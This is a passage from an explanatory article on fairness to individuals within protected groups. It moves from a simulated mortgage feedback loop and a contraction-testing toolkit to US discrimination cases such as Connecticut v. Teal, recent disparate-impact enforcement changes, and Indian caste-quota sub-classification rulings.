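Zhou and colleagues illustrated the idea by simulating 1,000 American households that applied for a mortgage every year from 2002 to 2020, using real income data for Black, white and Asian households. The lender approved everyone for the first two years, then scored households by their past defaults and by whether their income was at least $15,000, retraining the scoring model each year. Average default rates fell to a similar level for all three races and for individual households. But this doesn't show that everyone got credit equally often, because the default rates cover only households that were offered loans. A household that defaults early and never gets another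 offer could be shut out for good without adding any more defaults.

### What the testing toolkit checks

The software toolkit by Nazarov and colleagues checks whether the effect of a system's starting state fades over time. The user describes a loop in which an AI system sends out a signal, people respond with some randomness, and their combined responses feed back into the system. The toolkit then estimates whether two copies of the loop, started in different states, move closer together on average when the same random events happen to both.

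The lender can implement the mixing rule by repeating last year's answer with probability 0.6, accepting with probability 0.2 and refusing with probability 0.2. If two copies of the same woman, one accepted last year and one refused, face the same random draw, they get different answers again with probability 0.6. The average distance between them therefore shrinks to 0.6 of what it was, whereas under the repeating rule it never shrinks.

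In general, let $F_m$ be the possible steps from one round to the next and $p_m$ their probabilities. The system is contractive on average if there is a constant $C$ below 1 such that

$$\sum_m p_m \frac{\lVert F_m(x) - F_m(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert} < C \quad \text{for every pair of different states } x \text{ and } x'.$$

Contraction on average guarantees ergodicity. The toolkit estimates $C$ by simulation. It can also run the loop many times from each of several starting values and plot the resulting distributions, so the user can see whether they end up alike.

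A good result doesn't prove that a real lender is fair, because the condition covers every pair of states and a simulation can try only some of them. Nazarov and colleagues say the toolkit's main limitation is estimating $C$ for large systems, because methods with a known margin of error work only for fairly small neural networks, and methods that handle networks of any size have no known margin of error. The user must also supply a model of how people respond to being accepted or refused. If that model assumes that refused applicants keep applying when many actually give up, the toolkit could pass a system that shuts them out for good.

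## What the law says about individuals inside a protected group

American courts have had to decide whether an employer can answer a woman's discrimination complaint by showing that it hires plenty of other women. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and it supports two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of one of these traits. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without a good job-related reason. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*.

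### A test that excluded too many and promotions that made up for it

Winnie Teal and three colleagues, all Black, had worked as provisional supervisors in a Connecticut welfare agency for almost two years. To keep the job they had to pass a written test, and all four failed. Their case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Connecticut et al. v. Teal et al* (1982).

The state had set the pass mark at 65, apparently to reduce the effect of a 6.7-point gap between the average scores of Black and white candidates, but a large gap in pass rates remained. More than a year after the four sued, and about a month before the trial, the state chose 46 supervisors from those who had passed. It considered past work, supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative action programme, though the state disputed that label.

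| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54.2%) | 206 (79.5%) |
| Promoted | 11 | 35 |
| Promoted, as a share of those who passed | 42% | 17% |
| Promoted, as a share of those who took the test | 22.9% | 13.5% |

If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 38 of them would have reached the second stage instead of 26. The promotions more than offset this shortfall in the group's total, but they did not help the candidates who had failed. Connecticut argued that the final result, the "bottom line", was a complete defence.

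The Court rejected this five to four. Justice William Brennan's opinion relied on a clause of Title VII that forbids employers to classify people in ways that deprive "any individual of employment opportunities". The clause concerns opportunities, so a test that blocks people from being considered can break the law even if the employer later promotes enough others of the same race. Brennan wrote that Congress never meant to let an employer discriminate against some employees merely because it treats other members of their group well.

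The Court did not hold that the test was illegal. Connecticut could still win by showing that the test measured skills a supervisor needs. Brennan also accepted that a balanced workforce can be relevant evidence in disputes over whether an employer meant to discriminate.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that Title VII aims to protect individuals but argued that a disparate-impact claim is by its nature about a group. The four employees had proved their case with group figures from the first stage, so he thought it illogical to stop the state from answering with group figures from the whole process. He pointed out that if only one Black candidate had taken the test, nobody could have claimed disparate impact.

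Powell was right about how disparate-impact claims work. Fifty-three white candidates also failed, and if the test had nothing to do with the job, the employer wronged them in the same way. But they had no disparate-impact claim, because the test hadn't excluded white candidates disproportionately. Four white employees joined the lawsuit under a state law that required promotion exams to be job related. So the majority protected individuals, but only those whose group had done worse at some stage. Its reply to Powell is still strong, because someone excluded by an irrelevant test gains nothing when the employer promotes a stranger of the same race.

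Powell also warned that employers could avoid the ruling by combining the test score with all other factors in one overall decision. Only the final rates would then count, and Connecticut could have promoted six Black candidates instead of 11 and still satisfied the 80% rule.

This warning matters more now that software can combine hundreds of facts into one score. Since 1991, Title VII has allowed courts to treat a hiring process as a single practice if its elements cannot be separated. Someone ruled out by one irrelevant column in the data may then have only the overall rates to rely on. But if an employer uses the score to decide whom to interview, the score is a barrier like Connecticut's test, and fair hiring among the people interviewed is no defence.

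### When an employer excludes only some women

Brennan relied on two earlier cases in which the employer's rule explicitly mentioned sex. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), Ida Phillips applied for a job as an assembly trainee. The company told her it wasn't accepting applications from women with pre-school-age children, although it employed men who had them.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court, women were 70% to 75% of the applicants for the job and 75% to 80% of the people hired. On those figures, a woman was at least as likely as a man to be hired, and up to 1.7 times as likely. The appeals court had therefore found "no discrimination against women as a whole", as quoted in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corporation Brief Amicus Curiae*, a brief the federal government filed in the case.

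The Supreme Court overturned that decision because the company had one policy for mothers and another for fathers. But it sent the case back so the company could try to prove that small children interfered more with mothers' work than with fathers'. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but objected to giving the company that chance. He thought an employer could require all parents to meet the same standard of performance, but could not assume that mothers would fall short.

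This employer would have passed an audit by sex alone, and a subgroup audit would have detected the discrimination only if it included parenthood. The Court needed neither audit because comparing Phillips with a man in the same position was enough.

In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a pension rule applied to every female employee, but its results were unfair to only some of them. The department had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. It paid retired men and women the same monthly pension, but because women live longer on average, it required them to contribute 14.84% more than men on the same salary.

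The department's figures were accurate, and the charge was roughly fair to women as a class, since they would collect more pension payments. It was unfair to the many women who would die earlier than the average man, because they took home less pay throughout their careers and got nothing extra in return. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the statute required "fairness to individuals rather than fairness to classes", so even a true generalisation about women did not justify charging an individual woman more.

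The department replied that equal contributions would be unfair to men, who would then subsidise women's pensions. The Court answered that all group insurance involves such subsidies. Healthy employees subsidise the medical care of sick ones, and single employees subsidise the pensions of married ones. The Court thought only habit made one subsidy seem less fair than another.

This reasoning conflicts with some of the standard remedies in machine learning. A separate life table for each sex is calibrated within groups, meaning it is right on average for women and for men, but the Court still rejected its use. The 1991 amendments also ban employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. American employers therefore generally cannot use separate thresholds, the most accurate way to equalise acceptance rates.

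The Court kept the *Manhart* ruling narrow. It refused to order refunds, because they could have ruined pension funds that had acted in good faith. It also said that an employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree use the money to buy a pension on the open market. Since insurers could charge women more for the same monthly income, a woman might still get a smaller pension.

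### No right to an equal chance

All three cases concern barriers. An employer may not exclude or charge someone under a rule that mentions a protected trait, apart from narrow exceptions, or use an irrelevant test that disproportionately excludes one group. None requires the employer to give equally qualified members of a group the same chance, or to hold a lottery among them, whether or not they have a moral claim to an equal chance. Powell noted that Title VII doesn't even require employers to hire on merit.

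The 2017 example can be recast as a hiring decision in which the employer accepts everyone with a degree. Two of the four men and two of the four women have one, and it has nothing to do with the job. Women 3 and 4 are certain to be rejected, but they have no claim under *Teal*, because the requirement excludes half of each sex. They have no claim under *Phillips* or *Manhart* either, because the employer applies the same rule to men. The law treats this $C_1$ and the ensemble alike.

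*Teal* also would not clearly help the women who lost job offers because a model rewarded long hair as a proxy for being female. Rewarding long hair favoured women as a group, so men would have the stronger disparate-impact claim.

### The four-fifths rule and the retreat from enforcement

The 80% rule, which lawyers usually call the four-fifths rule, comes from guidelines that four federal agencies issued in 1978. Failing it generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. In *Teal*, the Black pass rate was 68% of the white rate, so the test failed the rule. The promotions failed it in the opposite direction, since white candidates were promoted at only 59% of the rate for Black candidates.

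The rule compares groups with each other, so its result does not depend on which members of a group the employer selects. After *Teal*, the rule applies to each pass-fail stage as well as the final total, but it still compares groups. Under the same guidelines, the agencies will usually not take action against an employer whose overall process has no disparate impact. The Court read this as a policy about how the agencies use their resources, which takes no rights away from an individual who wants to sue.

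The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, directs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to remove disparate-impact claims from its enforcement work, including by dropping lawsuits, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC then decided to stop investigating these complaints (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*). In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the Federal Trade Commission has since stopped pursuing such cases too (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

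The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, gives the fullest defence of the change. It mainly argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes employers to make decisions by race. The opinion cites the city of New Haven, which refused to use the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had broken Title VII. Unlike Teal and her colleagues, the firefighters who had earned promotion lost out because of their group's good result.

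The opinion concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact should serve only to expose likely intentional discrimination. It sets three limits:

- Ordinary requirements such as aptitude tests count as job related unless they have no plausible connection to the job.
- The person suing must prove that a specific practice caused the gap.
- That person must also identify an alternative that works equally well and has less impact.

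Under the first limit, people in Teal's position would seldom win. They could still show that a test had excluded Black candidates disproportionately, but the employer would need to do little to defend it. Former leaders of the EEOC object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. The opinion also reads "business necessity", the phrase in the statute, to cover practices that are merely convenient or helpful. This stretches the phrase considerably, although some of the Court's language in a 2015 housing case supports giving defendants more leeway.

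The guidelines were still in force in June 2026. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected that it would rescind its part of them in November, effective January 2027, and other agencies could continue to use them. Olson and Savage (2026) reported in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* that the commission also voted two to one in July to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by race and sex. Without these reports, the government would find it harder to see even simple gaps between groups, let alone differences within them.

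Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and neither an executive order nor a legal opinion can repeal a statute. Experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep checking their selection methods. But many applicants never learn that software screened them out. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Burrows regards existing civil rights law as one of the few ways to hold employers responsible for this.

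The bottom-line argument has come up again in a dispute about schools. Four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, admit pupils by a lottery among those with high enough test scores. Pupils from more affluent schools, where Asian American children are concentrated, need higher scores to enter the lottery. A parents' group says the policy is meant to disadvantage Asian Americans. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans' share of admitted pupils was not lower than their share of applicants. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the parents must show that kind of harm (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*).

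An Asian American child who narrowly missed the lottery has much the same complaint as Teal, since the success of others in the group doesn't help that child. But *Teal* doesn't settle the case, because the parents allege intentional discrimination, and Brennan thought a good overall result for the group could count as evidence for the defendant in such disputes.

### Quotas within quotas in India

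Indian law directly regulates how benefits are spread inside protected groups. The constitution allows governments to reserve public jobs and university places for the Scheduled Castes, whose members were long treated as untouchable, the Scheduled Tribes, and a large category called Other Backward Classes (OBCs). In central government jobs filled by open competition, the quotas are 15%, 7.5% and 27% respectively. A quota sets only the group's total, so better-off members could take every reserved place without violating it.

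In *Indra Sawhney v. Union of India* (1992), the Supreme Court of India upheld the quota for Other Backward Classes but required the government to exclude the "creamy layer", meaning members who have advanced enough not to need the help. The rules exclude, among others, the children of senior officials and families with incomes above a limit. The government set this limit at 100,000 rupees a year in 1993 and had raised it to 800,000 by 2017. People in the creamy layer can still compete for unreserved places.

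India's quota for Other Backward Classes (OBCs) didn't spread jobs and university places evenly among the communities it covers. A government commission under G. Rohini, a retired chief justice of the Delhi High Court, examined about 130,000 central government jobs filled under the quota over five years, along with university admissions. In 2018 it found that about a quarter of the listed communities had taken 97% of the jobs and places. Ten communities had taken nearly 25%, while 994 others shared 2.68% and 983 had received nothing.

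These figures show a very uneven spread across communities, but not how unfair it was to their members, because communities range from a few thousand people to millions and India has not published a full caste count since the 1931 census. If the ten most successful communities made up a quarter of all OBCs, their share of the jobs would be proportionate. Size is a much weaker explanation for the 983 communities that got nothing, unless nearly all of them are tiny.

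Sub-classification, which divides a quota among smaller groups, is the obvious remedy. The Court accepted it for OBCs in 1992 but rejected it for Scheduled Castes in *E.V. Chinnaiah v. State of Andhra Pradesh* (2004). Andhra Pradesh had split its 15% quota into parts of 1%, 7%, 6% and 1%. Five judges held that the Scheduled Castes form a single class, which a state may not divide.

A seven-judge bench overruled that decision by six to one in *State of Punjab v. Davinder Singh* (2024). Punjab had given two communities, the Balmikis and the Mazhabi Sikhs, first preference for half of the posts reserved for Scheduled Castes. The majority held that a state may favour the worse-off castes in this way if it has data showing they are inadequately represented. The state may not give them the whole quota, and courts can review its reasons.

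The lone dissenter, Justice Bela Trivedi, argued that states have no power to create sub-quotas within the Scheduled Castes. The constitution lets only Parliament change the list of Scheduled Castes once the president has issued it, and she thought that preferring some castes on the list amounted to changing it. The majority replied that the list identifies who belongs to the category but doesn't make its members equally disadvantaged, and that a sub-quota removes nobody from the list.

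Many opponents also object on policy grounds, saying that the stigma of untouchability affects all these castes and that dividing them weakens a group that needs to act together. Supporters reply that castes can share a stigma and still have very unequal access to jobs, and that solidarity is a lot to ask of communities that rarely get any of the posts. Opponents also fear that state governments will reward whichever castes vote for them. The requirement for data is meant to prevent this, but its success will depend on how closely judges examine the numbers.

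A third worry is that posts reserved for the poorest castes will stay empty because those castes have too few qualified candidates. Punjab's rule avoids this by giving the two communities only first preference, so any posts they don't fill go to other Scheduled Caste candidates. A state that sets aside a fixed share needs a similar rule for unfilled posts.

Sub-classification still works with group totals, only for smaller groups, so the most prosperous Balmiki families could take every post offered to Balmikis. Four of the seven judges therefore favoured excluding a creamy layer among the Scheduled Castes too. Justice B.R. Gavai argued that belonging to the same caste does not make the child of a senior official and the child of a village labourer equals. Critics answer that wealth doesn't protect people from caste prejudice, so the quota shouldn't depend on need alone. The judges' remarks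 did not bind the government, because the case was about sub-classification, and the cabinet rejected the exclusion within days.
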